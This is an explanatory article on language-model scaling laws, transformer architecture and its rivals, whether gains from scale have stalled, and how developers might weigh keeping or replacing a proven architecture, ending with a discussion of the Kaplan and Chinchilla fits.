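# Scaling laws as a reason to keep a proven AI architecture, and whether gains from scale have hit a wall

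## Scaling laws, model architecture and the meanings of "hitting a wall"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, training them on more text and using more computing power. The improvement has followed regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Almost all of these models are based on the transformer, a design that researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. People disagree about whether developers have good reason to keep a design that still improves with size, and about whether the improvement is running out, or has "hit a wall".

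### What a model learns and what the training costs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 1.39 if it gave a probability of one quarter, and zero if it gave a probability of one.

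A lower loss is better, but the average loss can't reach zero. After "she opened the", a dozen continuations make sense, and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. Researchers call the loss from this unpredictability the irreducible loss. A better or bigger model can lower only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training repeatedly adjusts to lower the loss. Training tokens measure how much text the model processes. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that each training token takes about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction,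 and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A run with twice the compute can take twice as long or use twice as many chips, as Isola told students in an MIT lecture on scaling.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining, so a limit in pretraining would not necessarily limit what developers can achieve with other uses of compute.

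### Inside a transformer

An architecture is the design of a network: which operations it applies, in what order, and how its parts connect. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the transformer as a stack of identical blocks, or layers, commonly from 12 to 96 of them and sometimes more. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token's meaning and position. The vector then passes up through the stack, and every layer revises it in the same way:

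1. A normalization step rescales the vector so that its numbers stay in a range where training works well.
2. Attention collects information from the earlier tokens, and the layer adds the result to the vector.
3. After another normalization step, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector on its own, and the layer adds that result too.

In a residual connection, a layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. This lets information pass directly from the bottom of the stack to the top, where a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

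Most would-be successors to the transformer change its attention mechanism. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". "It" could still mean the chicken or the road, so a useful vector for "it" should draw on both. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares the query of "it" with the key of every earlier token, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. "Chicken" and "road" match well, so they contribute most. A layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, because words relate to one another in several ways.

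In full attention, every token can draw on every earlier token. This had a large practical advantage over earlier recurrent networks, which worked through a text one token at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out that attention handles all positions of a training text at once and connects any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

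For short texts, the computation spent on comparing tokens hardly matters. By the operation count in Kaplan and colleagues, the comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the network only when the text has about twelve times as many tokens as each vector has entries. For vectors with 4,096 entries, that is about 49,000 tokens. Long documents, large codebases and long chains of reasoning go well past this length. They also need a lot of memory, because a model that is generating text has to store the keys and values of every token so far.

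*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to reduce this computation. Linear attention condenses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. This keeps the computation per token constant, but the model can no longer retrieve a particular earlier token. State space models, which come from a different mathematical tradition, have much the same trade-off. Sparse attention keeps all the earlier tokens but reads only a selection of them, which works as long as the selection contains what the model needs. Hybrid models mix layers of different kinds. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has three linear attention layers for each layer that can retrieve individual tokens.

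Hybrids have quickly become common. In Tan and colleagues' inventory, they account for none of the 6 documented releases in 2022–2023, 9 of 25 in 2024–2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to late September. The researchers chose the releases by hand and define "hybrid" broadly, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact shares. The eleven high-scoring open-weight models they examined, whose parameters anyone can download, all still had some way of retrieving individual tokens.

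A mixture of experts is a separate change that affects the feed-forward part of the model and can leave attention as it was. Each layer holds many feed-forward networks, the "experts", and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. Total parameters count everything the model stores, while active parameters count only what one token passes through. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The arithmetic per token depends on the active number, but memory, communication between chips and the updating of parameters still grow with total size. In early tests, Tao and colleagues saw training slow down as they added experts, even though the useful work per token had barely changed.

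Whether a model changed in these ways still counts as a transformer is partly a matter of taste. A mixture-of-experts model with full attention clearly does. A network made only of linear-attention layers is a serious departure, and most hybrids fall somewhere in between.

### Power laws and straight lines

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. The curve is usually a power law, so each time the input grows by a given factor, the reducible loss falls by a fixed fraction. For example, in a hypothetical family of models with an irreducible loss of 1.5, every tenfold increase in compute might remove a fifth of the reducible loss.

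| Compute (units) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.800 | 2.300 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 2.140 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 2.012 | 0.128 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 1.910 | 0.102 |

On ordinary axes this curve drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, each tenfold increase in compute is one step to the right and each loss of a fifth is one fixed step down. The steps never change, so the points lie on a straight line. In symbols, if L is the loss, C the compute and E the irreducible loss, then

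L = E + A · C^(−γ), and so log(L − E) = log A − γ · log C.

The constant A sets the height of the line, and the scaling exponent γ sets how steeply it falls. In the invented family, γ is about 0.097, so halving the reducible loss takes about 1,300 times the compute. The measured exponents for language models are also small. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95.

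The line is straight only after one subtracts the irreducible loss, E. A plot of total loss bends as it nears E, even when the power law holds perfectly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. No theorem guarantees that a line will continue, either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different ranges can have different slopes.

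### A lower line or a steeper one

A better architecture can shift the whole line down or make it steeper. If a new design reaches every loss with half the compute of the old one, its compute-equivalent gain (how many times as much compute the old design would need to match it) is 2 at every scale. If the line is steeper, the gain grows with scale. Suppose a rival to the invented family starts level with it at one unit of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rival's reducible loss by 22 percent instead of 20. The rival's gain is a negligible 1.3 at 10 units, 2.8 at 10,000 units and about 8 at 100 million units.

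Comparing designs at only one size cannot tell these cases apart. It can even favor a design that does worse at other sizes, since lines with different slopes cross somewhere. Comparisons across sizes require careful tuning of every design at each size. Otherwise, a badly tuned design will look like one that scales badly.

Researchers disagree about whether architectural changes usually shift the scaling line or change its slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of today's models fix the exponents, so that tenfold compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.68 whatever the details of the design. In their view, architecture and data can only shift the line. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the published loss data they fit are consistent with it but don't rule out small differences in slope. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How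 Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, agree that this is the conventional view but report a counterexample, a transformer that grows deeper during training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21. They project a gain of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP, but that is some 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. Small differences in slope are generally hard to measure over a short range of compute, and they matter most far outside that range.

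### Four things that people call a wall

In late 2024, press reports claimed that leading laboratories were struggling to produce better models, while the heads of some of those laboratories denied hitting a wall. Wolfe thought in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that both sides could be right, depending on what "slowing down" meant. "Hitting a wall" can refer to at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

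The narrowest meaning of "hitting a wall" is a loss wall, where loss stops falling as the fitted curve predicts. Researchers can test for one by fitting a curve to small runs, recording its prediction, and then training a much larger model. Chen and colleagues did this on a modest scale when they trained a model with eight times the compute of any run in their fit, and its loss matched the prediction. If a run does miss the prediction, a true departure from the curve is possible, since *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites measured curves that break or bend, but poor tuning or stale data can also cause a single miss. Several independent misses in the same direction would be convincing evidence of a true departure. Outsiders can seldom check this for the largest models, because companies such as OpenAI have stopped publishing most of the necessary details.

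Even if loss falls exactly as predicted, models can hit a usefulness wall, where they get better at predicting text but not at answering questions, writing software or whatever else people want from them. Only scores on tasks can show this, preferably for a series of models whose losses are also known. The tests must be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and their questions must not have leaked into the training text, which would inflate the scores. Task scores can also provide evidence against such a wall. Wolfe describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, which would have been hard if lower loss had stopped bringing better performance on that task.

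A cost wall is the point where ability keeps improving but the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Neither kind of measurement bears directly on this, because it depends on prices, running costs and what buyers will pay. Whether an improvement is worth its cost can differ between a casual chatbot user and a drug company, and the answer changes whenever chips get cheaper or someone finds a more efficient method. The relevant evidence is therefore spending, revenue and the value of the work that only a better model can do.

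Last, there may be a supply wall, if developers run out of text, chips, electricity or money. Researchers can test this claim by measuring stocks and growth rates and checking how well substitutes work. How much a shortage of text matters is disputed. Wolfe takes the shortage of fresh web text seriously, whereas Liu and Gore suspect that pretraining is limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of unique text, in which case reusing text would help a lot. A supply wall can also be mistaken for a loss wall. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when only parameters or only data grow, so a developer short of text would see the curve flatten even if the architecture was sound.

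Ordinary diminishing returns are not a wall in any of these senses. In the invented table, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute shrinks, from 0.200 down to 0.102, yet every row fits the scaling law exactly. All power laws have diminishing returns, and language models showed them throughout the years when nobody spoke of a wall. Shrinking gains can lead to a cost wall if their value shrinks too, but the loss curve doesn't show how much a small drop in loss is worth.

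## The argument for keeping an architecture that still improves with size

A developer who wants a better language model can enlarge its current design or look for a better one. Scaling curves seem to favor enlarging, because they let the developer estimate the result in advance. No single source makes the whole case, but the pieces add up to this argument:

1. The current design improves predictably as it grows.
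2. A predictable gain is worth more than an uncertain one.
3. Developers have to prove a new design again at every size, with new software and new ways for training to fail.
4. So they should keep the current design while its curve holds.

This is usually sound advice for a team about to start one very expensive training run. But it is a weak reason to stop looking for alternatives, mainly because a design's scaling curve contains no information about other designs.

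### Where the argument comes from

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues tested how much the shape of a transformer matters. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the depth, the width, the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward networks. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If shape matters so much less than size, making a model larger looks like a better use of effort than redesigning it.

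But lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about 1.8 times the compute, because the compute curve in the same paper has an exponent of about 0.05. The paper also has evidence that architecture matters more than shape does. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. So the paper supports leaving a transformer's proportions alone, but not the idea that all architectures are about equally good.

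OpenAI applied the lesson the same year with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 kept GPT-2's architecture, except that some layers used a sparse form of attention that covers only nearby tokens. OpenAI trained eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and chose the layer dimensions mostly to spread the work evenly over its chips. The loss stayed close to the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

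The independent writer Gwern turned this result into a general thesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong version is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, such as attention or convolution, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behavior will emerge. Gwern attributed a weaker view to DeepMind, that compute matters but researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. He called GPT-3's design obsolete and guessed that OpenAI had kept it mostly because the supporting software already worked.

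An older essay, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), also gives the argument some support. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of growing computing power beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. In 1997, for example, a chess program relying on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. This is a reason to distrust hand-built structure but not a reason to prefer transformers, since Sutton favors search and learning in general and defends no particular network. His speech recognition example even favors switching. Statistical models beat hand-built linguistic knowledge in the 1970s, but anyone who had stayed with them because they scaled would have missed the much better results that deep learning later achieved with still more computation.

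Among large developers, Meta makes this argument most plainly in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the Llama 3 models. It names data, scale and "managing complexity" as the three levers for building good models. To keep training stable, Meta chose a dense transformer, in which every token uses all the parameters, over a mixture of experts. It also avoided more complex reinforcement learning methods in the later stages of training because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The largest model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2. Meta credited the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger scale.

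### How well the premises hold

The premise that models improve predictably with size is well supported for loss. People have also been too quick to see a plateau. Before GPT-3, doubling the size of a model had added only 1.5 percent to the best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Some researchers argued from this that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3, about ten times as large as the bigger of the two models they had compared, then raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent with no examples of the task in its prompt.

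It is much harder to predict what a lower loss will be good for. The Llama 3 team noted that existing scaling laws usually predict loss, not benchmark scores, and that they can be noisy and unreliable. As far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the size they did. According to his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many people at first thought GPT-3 was a colossal waste for a moderate increase in scores.

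Whether a predictable gain is worth more than an uncertain one depends partly on the size of each. A company that can afford only one large run a year, with a product depending on it, has good reason to avoid risk, while a company that runs hundreds of small experiments can average over its failures and should care more about the expected gain. The predictable gain also requires a large increase in compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by another 10 percent takes about eight times as much.

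Scaling up also makes a better architecture more valuable. If a new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2, it is worth $2 million on a run that costs $10 million and $200 million on a run that costs $1 billion. The small experiments needed to find such a design don't become a hundred times more expensive, but a failed large run does. Bigger budgets therefore strengthen the case both for searching for new designs and for being cautious about adopting them.

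Meta's own history shows that proving a new design is hard but can quickly become easier. Less than nine months after the Llama 3 report, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the company's first mixture-of-experts models and explained that such models reach higher quality than dense ones for the same training compute. The switch shows that a stability problem may justify only a delay in adopting a new design. It doesn't show that choosing a dense model for Llama 3 was a mistake, because Meta had also more than doubled its training data and added images and video, and it published no dense model trained in the same way for comparison.

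Enlarging a familiar design can also require a lot of new engineering. Meta said it had to overhaul its recipe for the later stages of training and rebuild its reinforcement learning software because of the size of its largest Llama 4 model, which has nearly two trillion parameters. Some tools make new designs easier to test. Meta described a technique for choosing settings, such as learning rates, that carry over between models of different width and depth, which removes some of the tuning at each new size. Reports from the MiniMax and Kimi developers describe in more detail what it takes to replace attention itself.

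### Why a good curve is not enough

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A smooth scaling curve shows that a large transformer is better than a small one. To justify keeping the transformer, a developer needs to know how it compares with another design of the same size, trained on the same data.

Other designs may well improve smoothly with size too. Gwern thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked, though they would have needed much more compute to train, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. If he is right, predictable improvement is common among neural networks and doesn't make the transformer special. The choice then depends on the height and slope of each design's scaling curve. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) set out to compare these for many transformer variants on shared software and hardware.

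If all designs improve with size at the same rate, as Liu and Gore suspect, a design that leads in a careful small test will lead at every size, and there is much less reason to demand new proof at each one. The argument for keeping the transformer is therefore strongest when the rates differ and nobody can measure them well, but in that case the transformer's supporters can't be confident that it improves faster either.

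If the transformer's scaling curve flattened, that would not show that another design does better. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a transformer eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty. A shortage of text could hold back every architecture at once, and a team that replaced its attention layers might see the new curve flatten at the same place. A stall would still be a reason to test other designs, especially those that learn more from the same text.

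### A challenger that loses every small test

A sensible testing program can reject the better design, as the following example shows. Let C be compute, measured in multiples of a small test run. Suppose the current design, the incumbent, has a reducible loss of C^(−0.05), with the exponent taken from Kaplan and colleagues. A challenger has a reducible loss of 1.1 × C^(−0.055), so its loss starts 10 percent higher but falls slightly faster as compute grows. The last column gives the challenger's compute-equivalent gain, which is below 1 when the incumbent is more efficient.

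| Compute (multiples of the test run) | Incumbent's loss | Challenger's loss | Challenger compared with incumbent | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 10.0% worse | 0.15 |
| 10^3 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 6.3% worse | 0.30 |
| 10^6 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 2.7% worse | 0.59 |
| 10^8 | 0.398 | 0.399 | 0.3% worse | 0.94 |
| 10^9 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.8% better | 1.18 |
| 10^12 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 4.2% better | 2.36 |

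The curves cross where C^0.005 = 1.1, so C = 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10^8. If the test run took 10^18 FLOP, they would cross at 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The challenger would lose at 10^18, 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, so a team that looked only at which design won would drop it.

A team that compared the gaps would see the challenger's deficit shrink from 10 to 6.3 to 2.7 percent, and its compute-equivalent gain double with every thousandfold increase in compute. This trend is the useful result of the tests, although extrapolating it is risky. If the challenger's true exponent were 0.056, the curves would cross at about 8 million times the test run; if it were 0.054, they would cross at about 22 billion times. An error of 0.001 in either direction can move the crossing from a size developers have already reached to one they may never reach. Kaplan and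 colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 between random starting points, much more than the gap between the two designs near the crossing.

The example also shows why a developer often loses little by switching somewhat late. At 10^9, a developer that stayed with the incumbent would need only about 1.2 times the compute to match the challenger, and switching could easily cost more than that extra compute. At 10^12 it would need more than twice the compute, so never switching would waste a great deal. Gwern cites real crossings of this kind from language processing, published between 2001 and 2017, in which a method that started behind overtook another as the amount of data grew.

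### Chips that suit the incumbent

One objection to the evidence comes from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), which argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. The field grew quickly only after researchers started using graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

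Today's chips suit some neural networks better than others. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to handle rotated objects better. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that as chipmakers optimize for transformers, researchers may neglect other language model designs, such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. The transformer itself owes part of its success to how well its parallel training suits the available chips.

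A developer choosing a design this year has to train it on chips it can buy, so the reason the transformer runs well on them hardly matters. A design that needs fewer operations but takes twice as long on those chips is a worse choice. *Beyond Moore's Law* also grants that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her argument shows that the winning design isn't necessarily the best, but developers can't use it to identify a better one.

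*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. But Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and noted that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for models that already have customers. In 2020, Hooker could cite GPT-3's training cost of over $12 million as painfully high. The price of a new chip would deter a leading laboratory less today, but it would still stop most university groups.

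Lock-in comes from more than chips. Every year of work on transformers adds software, trained engineers and known fixes that a rival lacks, so the transformer's practical lead can grow even if the design has no greater inherent advantage. Developers have still changed their architectures considerably. Meta adopted mixtures of experts, and hybrids made up most of the 2026 releases in Tan and colleagues' inventory. But these changes keep much of the existing machinery, including the matrix multiplications that the chips do well. They are evidence that developers can move to a similar design. It is an open question whether developers could move to one as different from the transformer as capsule networks were from ordinary vision models.

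### What it is worth to keep searching

The other main objection is that research on alternatives has option value, because it lets a developer switch later without committing it to do so. Suppose a laboratory uses 2 percent of its compute to study rival designs and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding one with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The expected benefit is 5 percent of its compute budget, more than twice the share it used, even though the search will probably fail. The benefit is larger if the new design is used for several generations of models.

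Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, told the TED AI conference in October 2025 that AI research was almost certainly exploiting a known solution too much and exploring too little, VentureBeat reported. He recalled the researchers who were refining recurrent networks just before the transformer made most of their work irrelevant. He thinks more people would look for something better if the transformer were less successful. Jones has a stake in the matter because he co-founded Sakana AI, a company that works on alternatives. But he also says, in an article by the Japanese banking group MUFG, that current research on the transformer still has enormous value to offer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as also betting on a successor, one that will bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs.

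The history of recurrent networks makes a successor to the transformer plausible, but it can't be used to estimate the odds, because people remember the replacement that worked and forget the many that didn't. Researchers may also do better to look for improvements outside architecture. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This is a good argument against relying on size alone, but the small Llama 3 is a standard dense transformer, so its success doesn't support switching to a new architecture.

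A company may also prefer to let others search for new architectures. Researchers at Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. As long as laboratories or universities publish their discoveries, a company can keep its own search small and copy what works. If every company reasons this way, the field explores less than it should. Jones's complaint can therefore be right even if each company is acting sensibly. The complaint gets more serious as laboratories publish less, because companies then have fewer designs to copy.

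### When to keep, test or switch

A developer can turn all this into a rough calculation. Let B be the cost of the next large run and G the compute-equivalent gain that a new design would have at that size. If the design works, it is worth (G − 1) × B, the extra amount the developer would have to spend on the old design to match it. Let p be the probability that it works at full size, S the cost of switching, and F the loss if the run fails. Switching pays when

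p × (G − 1) × B > S + (1 − p) × F.

Suppose the run costs $500 million, the expected gain is 1.5, the chance of success is 60 percent and new software costs $50 million. The left side is $150 million. If a failure would waste the whole run, the right side is $250 million, and the developer should keep the old design. If the team could detect a failure after a fifth of the run, the right side falls to $90 million, and the developer should switch. Detecting failure early can therefore matter as much as the size of the gain. The left side should also include any savings from using the new design for several runs or from lower operating costs afterwards.

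A developer should therefore keep its architecture for the next large run unless a rival passes this calculation with cautious values of G and p. An unbroken scaling curve for the current design helps set the baseline, but the developer still needs to look at rivals.

The team should test rival architectures continually, though most of the tests can be small. It should train each rival at several sizes, on the same data and with equally careful tuning as the current architecture, and record how the gap between them changes. A rival that trails deserves a larger test only if the gap is shrinking or it has some other advantage, such as handling long texts with less compute. The team should also measure both the number of operations and the actual cost on current chips. If a design needs few operations but is expensive to run, better software might reduce the cost.

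Before switching to a new design, the team should predict its loss at a size well above those already tested, train one model at that size, and check both the loss and the model's performance on the tasks customers care about. If the old design stops improving in the meantime, the team should train both designs on the same data before blaming the architecture. If neither improves, the team should look first at the data and the training method.

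## Theory: why returns diminish in loss but not always in usefulness

A developer planning a larger run needs to know how far the loss will fall and how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

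Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from stopping after a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

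The researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table below starts from Chinchilla and splits each tenfold increase in compute equally between parameters and tokens, so both grow about 3.2 times.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
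| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | – |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 0.051 |

The second increase takes ten times as many operations as the first but lowers the loss only about 70 percent as much, so each extra operation lowers it about a fourteenth as much. If the developer used the first tenfold increase only to add parameters, the loss would fall less than with a balanced increase, to 1.891, because the data term would stay at 0.163.

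The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed about 240 of the runs from the colors of the points in a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original paper had rounded the data exponent too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the original team's two other methods and with the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

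With the new constants, the losses in the table become 1.974, 1.921 and 1.886, and the gains shrink to 0.053 and 0.035. The floor is higher, so a model in the last row has only 0.069 of reducible loss left, compared with 0.124 under the old constants. That is about 44% less, even though both fits use largely the same runs.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training compute needed to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train small models on far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run after training.

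### A nearly perfect line with the wrong slope

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws for model size N and dataset size D. With plenty of data, the loss was (N_c/N)^0.076, and with a large enough model it was (D_c/D)^0.095, where N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Neither formula includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

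Developers followed this advice. Several of the largest models of the next two years, including DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, had 175 to 530 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Gopher's limited size added only 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added 0.25. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

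Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate. Kaplan's team timed this reduction for very long runs but measured losses partway through, when they were still higher than a short run would have reached with its own full reduction.

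The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of the paper's two datasets, Kaplan's method gave an exponent of 0.86 for how the best model size grows with compute. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, reduced the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, reduced it to 0.60. Matching the later fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, only reduced it to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size, instead of matching the learning rate's fall, gave 0.52, close to the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues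 had found.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came to a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one, and many of Kaplan's models were very small. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to Kaplan's model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with Kaplan's published 0.73.

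Kaplan's line looked trustworthy because the points lay so close to it. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, a straight line accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation. But the mistakes all grew steadily as the models got smaller, so they tilted the line without scattering the points. Poor tuning can tilt the line for loss in the same way. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss a lot for small models and very little for larger ones, so a team that tunes its small models poorly will overestimate how much scale helps.

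The choice of runs also matters. For *Gemstones*, a 2025 study led from the University of Maryland, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 transformers of varied width and depth, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and saved over 4,000 snapshots during training. They estimated the same exponent for the best model size from different subsets of the snapshots. One method gave 0.46 with all the main snapshots, 0.50 with those from the first 100 billion tokens, and 0.80 with those from after 120 billion. Another method's estimates ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75.

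With a hundred times the compute, an exponent of 0.46 means a model about 8 times as large, and 0.80 means one about 40 times as large. If the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is right, a developer who started from Chinchilla and chose the larger model would get a loss of 1.840 instead of 1.814, and so lose half of the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also has limits. It ignores a slight curve that they noticed in their own results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well, but that its predictions for larger runs get less accurate the further those runs are from the ones used in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the losses of 112 runs that used more compute from runs that used less, and the formula's average error was about 2.3 percent. A formula in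 which the effects of size and data depend on each other had an error of 0.6 percent. At a loss of 1.9, a 2.3 percent error is about 0.04, more than half the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. A large model that misses its predicted loss by that much hasn't necessarily hit a loss wall.

Errors in dividing up the compute can be quite cheap, though. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that a popular fitting method gives biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. They estimated that this bias would have wasted about $1.4 million of compute for the largest Llama 3 model.

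### Where the exponents come from

If researchers understood why loss follows a power law, they could tell whether a new architecture might make it fall faster with scale. Several theories propose different causes.

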